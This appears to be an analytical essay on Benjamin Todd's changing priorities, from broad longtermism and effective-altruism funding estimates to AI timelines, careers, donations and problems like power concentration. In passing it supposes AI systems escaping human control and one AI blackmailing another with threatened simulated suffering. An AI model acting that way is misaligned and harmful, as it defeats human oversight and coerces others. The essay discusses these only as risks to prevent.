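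Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year for a century, or about 18% in total. If faster growth shortened the period to 80 years, the total would fall to about 15%. But if the risk comes from each new technology, whenever it arrives, then faster growth brings the risks forward without changing the total. Todd cited Leopold Aschenbrenner, who modelled these effects and found that growth probably reduces existential risk overall. Todd still doubted that faster growth should be a top priority, because more direct ways of reducing risk seemed to offer much more leverage.

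This stems from a disagreement about how many things can improve the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal view, which the standard arguments support, from an expansive one. On the expansive view, there are many ways to improve the far future, and these determine the value of nearly all our choices. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion. Todd's search for a few key moments is closer to the minimal view.

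He also considered what he would do if longtermism were wrong, a possibility he took seriously because the philosophy was so new. One alternative was "near-termism", whose supporters tend to work on global health or factory farming. Todd thought the name was misleading because most of these people agree that future generations matter, but put more weight on work that is good by common sense. Koehler added that they also want feedback on whether their work is succeeding.

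Todd wasn't sure he would join them. He could imagine becoming a "medium-termist", like an economist who counts costs and benefits over hundreds of years but discounts the later ones heavily. He might then work on climate change or pandemics. AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) could also remain a top priority, because AI might cause a disaster or because medium-termists might want faster economic progress.

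The first of these reasons supports work on alignment more strongly. A disaster that killed everyone would be terrible for people alive today, as Todd's 2017 estimate of the cost per life saved assumed. But someone who mainly wants growth might prefer to speed AI up, and would value alignment only as far as it helped with that. So AI could stay near the top of the list while the work people do on it changes a good deal.

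### The August 2021 estimates

Todd told Koehler that many longtermists might think it reasonable to put 10% of resources into broad work, but that the actual share seemed to be much less than a couple of percent. In August 2021, he published figures in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* and called broad longtermism the most pressing gap. The figures describe 2019, and Todd had made most of the estimates in early 2020, before he spoke to Koehler, so they mostly provide the details behind his earlier impression rather than new evidence for it.

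To estimate funding, he averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, about $260 million a year. He added $100 million for donations influenced by GiveWell and guessed the rest, leaving out donors such as the Gates Foundation who did not give explicitly as effective altruists. The total was $416 million. He then used a 2019 survey to divide about 2,300 highly engaged members of the community by the problems they worked on. Valuing a year of each person's work at $100,000, a figure he said could be wrong by a factor of ten, brought the total to $652 million.

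He based the ideal on a survey of people at the 2020 EA Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders in effective altruism. He did not report how many answered.

| Area | Estimated share, 2019 | Leaders' ideal share |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 30% | 9% |
| Movement building, cause prioritisation and rationality | 17% | 23% |
| AI | 13% | 28% |
| Animal welfare | 12% | 8% |
| Biosecurity | 8% | 9% |
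| Broad longtermism | 1% | 9% |

The median answer for broad work was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 14%. Todd called 1% a generous estimate of its actual share. Open Philanthropy did not support it, he wasn't aware of any other donor in the community giving it more than $1 million a year, and he estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on it.

This conclusion hardly depends on the monetary value he assigned to labour. If we ignore money and count only people, a hundred of the 2,300 would be about 4%, which is still less than half of the median ideal.

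AI had the larger gap in percentage points. It received $40 million and the work of about 430 people. Raising its share from 13% to 28% would have taken nearly $100 million a year, about twice as much as closing the gap in broad work. Todd ranked broad work first because its gap was larger in proportion, which makes sense if returns diminish quickly. For example, if each doubling of resources in an area does the same amount of good, and the leaders' ideal is right, the next dollar for broad work would do about four times as much good as the next dollar for AI.

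This ideal is only one group's opinion, though. Todd noted that staff from longtermist organisations made up a larger share of the 2020 forum than of the similar Leaders Forum in 2019, and an organiser acknowledged in a comment on the *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities* that the 2019 event already skewed longtermist. Todd's own ideal was roughly similar to the leaders', and he expected EA Forum readers to agree.

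The survey also used "broad" more loosely than Todd had in September. Its question covered work to "reduce risk factors or cause other positive trajectory changes", with institutional decision-making as the example. Respondents could have counted influencing the values that AI locks in as broad work, although Todd had classed it as targeted. Part of the 10% may therefore have been support for the least popular of his four varieties.

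### Whether society already pays for it

Todd's 1% describes only the effective altruism community, whereas Ord's objection, that broad work already gets far more money than targeted work, concerns society as a whole. Weiler and colleagues quote Ord's principle that a group should use its resources to bring the world's spending closer to the ideal. By that principle, a gap within effective altruism is no reason to spend more if governments have already filled it. The leaders may have allowed for this, since they were asked how much their own community should allocate, but Todd did not report their reasons.

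Koehler had raised a similar worry in 2020, and Todd conceded that neither preventing great-power conflict nor designing better institutions for global public goods was especially neglected. Preventing war is the harder of these examples to defend, because diplomats and defence ministries already work on it. Ord's objection applies to it unless someone finds a part of the problem that those groups overlook, perhaps how a war would affect the control of dangerous new technologies.

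Improving institutional decision-making has a better chance. Governments spend enormous sums on making decisions, but much less on testing whether a different method would lead to better ones. Ord's comparison covers the whole category, so a donor can't use it to judge whether a particular project within it is short of money. Todd wanted the first grants and careers in this area mainly to find out whether it contained anything worth funding much more heavily.

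## 2022 to 2026: a focus on advanced AI

Although Todd called broad longtermism the most pressing gap in 2021, he has spent the last few years working on AI. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, he told Zershaaneh Qureshi why he had not switched sooner. Around 2016, after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, he had published a short call for people to work on AI. He still thought he could do more himself by building the effective altruism community, because it suited his skills and because people who want to do good in general can switch problems. As he came to expect advanced AI sooner, community building looked "one step more indirect" than working on AI. He now almost wishes he had started working on AI in 2016, as he had advised others to do.

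The change fits what he had said about community building in 2019. 80,000 Hours made a similar change in 2025, when it narrowed its focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. It kept its advice on other problems online, but had come to believe most of the very best careers now involve helping the world through the arrival of AGI.

According to *Changes to the 80k podcast*, 80,000 Hours expects about 80% of its episodes to be on AI. One reader replied that they now recommend the organisation to fewer people because it has become "an AI career funnel". By Todd's earlier reasoning this is a drawback, since people who come only for AI may be less willing to switch if AI turns out to be the wrong bet. Todd no longer runs 80,000 Hours. He is its president, but he said in July 2026, in the Super Data Science Podcast's *How to Find Solid Career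 Ground in the AI Era*, that he has no ongoing responsibilities there.

His own essays became more urgent too. On his Substack, Todd published *The case for AGI by 2030* in April 2025, and three weeks later *Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?*

### How soon the moment might come

Todd watches most closely for AI learning to do AI research by itself. He told Qureshi that each leading company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, who would design better AI, which would do better research. He cited an estimate by Forethought, a research organisation, that this could plausibly squeeze five years of progress into one. In February 2026 he was shocked to hear forecasters with good track records give a 10% chance of AI reaching this point within the year. He also cited Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.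 Todd began his answer with "I don't know" when asked whether he expected it soon himself.

In 2020, Todd saw Garfinkel's criticism of the argument for a sudden jump in AI as a reason for patience. He now thinks there is data on whether such a feedback loop would work. The number of AI researchers has grown by 30% to 40% a year, while the efficiency of AI algorithms has tripled each year. At those rates, efficiency improves about twelvefold in the time it takes the workforce to double. This probably overstates what extra researchers can do, because experiments need computer chips, and the companies' supply of chips was also growing. Todd acknowledges that millions of AI researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips.

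He plans for three scenarios, which he described in most detail in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, another interview from May 2026. In the fastest, AI takes over AI research within one to four years, and powerful general-purpose AI follows soon after, perhaps as early as 2028. In the second, AI takes over AI research in the early 2030s, and progress then depends on building many more chips, so the most powerful systems arrive towards the end of that decade. In the third, current methods stop producing gains or become too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for decades. Todd called this scenario "increasingly unlikely", although he thinks the cost of computing power could cause it.

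The first two scenarios are close to what he meant in 2020 by an unusually influential decade. Only the third leaves much room for patience. He has not said how much weight he now gives to patience, but in July he said "we only have this five year period" to help the transition go well.

Qureshi's written summary of the May interview says that we are privileged to live at the hinge of history, though Todd does not use that phrase in the interview. He calls the arrival of advanced AI one of the most important things ever to happen, and is amazed to be alive for it and able to help. He does not discuss MacAskill's 2019 demand for very strong evidence that we live at such a time. The trends Todd cites are much more specific than anything available in 2019, but they are mainly evidence that AI will arrive soon. MacAskill's definition of influence depends on whether people can steer it and know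 how to, which is a separate matter.

### Career plans for five to ten years

Todd rewrote his careers book, *80,000 Hours*, for a new edition in May 2026. Most of the book explains how to choose a career whatever problem the reader cares about, and a relatively small part covers his own views on AI.

Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that career plans should depend on when a person can do the most good, which may not be when AGI arrives. He said the best years are probably those just before and after AGI, but important work could continue for 10 or 15 years afterwards if change comes slowly. He therefore thinks everyone should plan for at least five to ten years.

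Some people argue for acting as if the fastest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would count for more. Todd told Qureshi that this advice may not suit a student who would still be at university when AGI arrived. The same student might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much after ten years in government. A person's ability to help rises over time, while the value of an extra person falls as more people join the field, and Todd said the best year is where these two curves cross.

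If a person's impact is their ability multiplied by the value of extra help, it peaks when their ability is growing at the same percentage rate as the value of extra help is falling. Suppose that value falls by 20% a year. A student whose abilities grow by 50% a year will have about 20% more impact next year than this year, while an official whose abilities grow by 5% will have about 16% less. This supports Todd's advice that younger people should usually prepare for the slower scenarios, and that established people can concentrate on the fastest one.

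He also thinks training is still worthwhile. He told The Cognitive Revolution that if a year of training makes someone 20% more productive, they recover the lost year in four or five years, so training is worthwhile even for someone who looks only five years ahead. This slightly overstates the benefit. Over five years, a person who trains for one year and then works for four at 120% does 4.8 years' worth of work, instead of the five they could have done without training. The table shows how much more productive training has to make someone to make up for the lost year, assuming they achieve nothing while training and every year matters equally.

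| Length of training | Five-year horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 11% |
| Two years | 67% | 25% |
| Three years | 150% | 43% |

A year of retraining in machine learning could easily pass this test, and Todd pointed out that many people can raise their impact by far more than 20%. Long training is harder to justify unless the most important years come at the end of the period. In 2020 he had said urgency might change the decision of someone unsure about a PhD. With a horizon of five to ten years, urgency would change many more people's decisions.

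Todd now advises trying for a job or fellowship within months. He suggests taking a short course on AI risk, talking to people at organisations that might hire, producing a piece of work to show them, and sending as many applications as possible. He admits many of the jobs are very competitive. Someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, for example at a start-up or in government.

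### Giving money sooner

Todd also wants people to give now. In May he told Qureshi that many people think AI is the most pressing problem but donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. He thinks this makes sense only if money is far less useful than labour in AI work, which he doubts. "Especially in these few years," he said, "there's a lot that can be done with money." His example was METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It wanted to do about 30 projects but had enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. More money would let it buy computing power and hire engineers who could otherwise earn huge salaries at AI companies.

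He had been making a similar case since December 2024. In the essay *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, he wrote that funding had not kept up with the field's growth. Over half of the philanthropic money came from one foundation, Good Ventures, which had stopped supporting several kinds of work, including on digital sentience. One reader of the EA Forum copy said the essay had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than planned so they could donate quickly, whereas a patient philanthropist would probably have kept the money invested.

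By May 2026 the shortage had eased. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that new funders had arrived and that a very good organisation could raise a lot of money quickly. Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their shares, probably worth tens of billions of dollars, though they would not sell them all at once. He thought extra money was still useful. The prospect of much larger donations later is a reason for smaller donors to give sooner, because their money will achieve more before the rest arrives.

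Todd has not given a new figure for how fast to donate. In 2020 his figure for someone who believed in a special decade was about 10% a year. A donor who took his five-year period literally and spread a fund evenly over it would give away about 20% of the original sum each year. The case for giving that fast is weaker if the slower scenarios are still likely, because in those scenarios the fund would run out before the most important years.

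Todd does advise people to build up substantial savings in case AI causes wages to collapse, in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024) and again in the Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*. These savings are for the saver's own security, so they have little to do with Trammell's case for investing now and giving more later. But both come out of the same income, and in his essays Todd leaves each person to decide how much to keep.

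### More than alignment

Todd told Qureshi that it used to be easy to feel that AI meant "the alignment challenge", which only technical researchers could help with. He now compares the coming change from AI to an Industrial Revolution that happens ten times faster and affects every part of society. He still ranks loss of control of AI as the top problem, but he now prioritizes several others too.

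The next problem is extreme concentration of power. As long as AI progress is exponential, a company two months ahead of its rival keeps the same proportional lead. If AI research starts to accelerate, a two-month lead becomes worth more and more, and one company could end up with a digital workforce as large as a country's. Governments could also use AI to watch everyone, which they have never had the staff to do. In July, Todd estimated that about 20 researchers specialise in this problem, compared with about 1,000 in alignment.

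If an extra 1% of effort did the same amount of good in both fields, a new researcher would achieve 50 times as much in the smaller one. 80,000 Hours still ranks loss of control first on a list meant to show where an extra person can do the most good. So it must think that loss of control is far more important, or that a new researcher can make much more progress on it. The second may well be true now, since a field of 20 people has few jobs and few people to train newcomers.

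Engineered pandemics come third. Below them is a group of less developed problems, some of which Todd's editor thought were too strange for the book. Todd took this as a sign that they were neglected enough to keep. One is gradual disempowerment, in which AI does what its owners want and nobody seizes power, but economic competition slowly pushes humans aside. Another is what to do about AI systems that may be able to suffer. Todd doubts that philosophers will settle in time whether AI systems can suffer, so he wants people to work out policies that make sense under uncertainty. Giving AI systems the same rights as humans would not work, because they could copy themselves until they dominated the population.

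Another issue is space governance. AI could make it possible to send out small self-replicating probes, and whoever launched them first might claim nearly all the matter and energy within reach. Nobody yet knows whether later arrivals could displace them. In July, Todd also mentioned outcomes worse than extinction, such as one AI system blackmailing another by threatening to create vast numbers of simulated minds that suffer.

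Todd did not return to his four varieties of longtermism in either of the May interviews, and he has not sorted these problems by variety. The table is an attempt to do so using his 2020 definitions.

| Problem | Closest variety | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Targeted on existential risk | Humans might never regain control |
| Engineered pandemics | Targeted on existential risk | The worst could kill nearly everyone |
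| Concentration of power | Existential risk or other path changes | Depends on how bad the regime is and how long it lasts |
| Gradual disempowerment | Existential risk or other path changes | Depends on how much people lose |
| AI welfare | Mostly other path changes | Early laws could shape how digital minds live for a very long time |
| Space governance | Mostly other path changes | The first claims may be permanent |
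| AI tools for better decisions | Broad | Better judgement helps with any danger |

The last row comes from Todd's *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, where he recommended building AI tools that help people find out what is true and make better decisions. In May he gave the examples of automatic fact-checking and an impartial AI adviser for governments, which would otherwise have to rely on advice from the companies they are meant to regulate. This is close to the work on institutional decision-making he favoured in 2017, with the advantage that the tools improve as AI does.

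Much of the rest is harder to classify than it would have been in 2020, because Todd is now fairly confident that the key moment is the arrival of advanced AI, but much less sure which danger will matter most then. So he supports several kinds of work at once, as he did in 2019. He wants some people to build support for an international pause of about a year if AI research starts to accelerate, and others to prepare in case there is no pause.

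### Whether existential risk should come first

Todd still ranks path changes above speed-ups. Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* covers the cost of delay in its first half and preventing extinction in its second. Todd joked on The Cognitive Revolution that Beff Jezos, an online campaigner for faster AI development, had read only the first half.

Bostrom concluded that people who want to do the most good should try above all to avoid existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published in January 2026, challenges that rule directly. It asks readers to imagine that small terrorist groups can make weapons capable of killing everyone, with a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but make society more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the future 5% worse for as long as it lasts. If a future with neither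 extinction nor this government is worth 1, accepting the government guarantees 0.95, while refusing it gives a 99% chance of 1, an expected value of 0.99. Bostrom's rule favours the government, even though that is the worse choice.

On these assumptions, the risk would have to be above 5% for the government to be worth having. Even Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is below that. But the example counts only one century of risk, while the loss of value lasts forever. If the 1% risk came back every century and only the government could prevent it, the total risk over six centuries without the government would be about 6%, which would make the government the better choice.

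One defence of Bostrom's rule is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was nearly ideal, which would leave few futures of middling value. The paper argues against this that a permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care, and that groups with different values might divide up the resources of space, which would make the future partly good. The paper also recommends delaying or improving decisions that could become permanent, such as how power over AI is shared, what rights digital minds have and who can claim resources in space.

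All three subjects are on Todd's list, and he credits Forethought with helping to get concentration of power taken seriously. In the May interviews, however, he neither endorsed nor answered the argument against Bostrom's rule. In July he said that 80,000 Hours looks for problems that could "permanently set us back or permanently end civilization". A future that is 5% worse forever is a permanent setback, so his statement doesn't settle the disagreement.

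Todd came closest to Forethought's position when he told The Cognitive Revolution that he liked MacAskill's idea of viatopia, in which people would try to put civilisation in a good position to choose a perfect society later instead of designing one now. MacAskill compares humanity to someone lost in the wilderness who doesn't know the way out but can still find water and climb to higher ground. For Todd, putting civilisation in a good position includes avoiding authoritarian government as well as extinction.

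The two aims can conflict in Todd's own proposals. He wants governments to be able to track where companies train powerful AI and to switch off large numbers of chips in an emergency. An off switch could stop an AI system that had escaped control, but it would also give whoever held it a great deal of power, so it matters a good deal who that would be. If the switch cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8% but made the future 3% worse in the cases where humanity survived, the expected value would fall from 0.90 to about 0.89. The switch would still be an improvement under Bostrom's rule.
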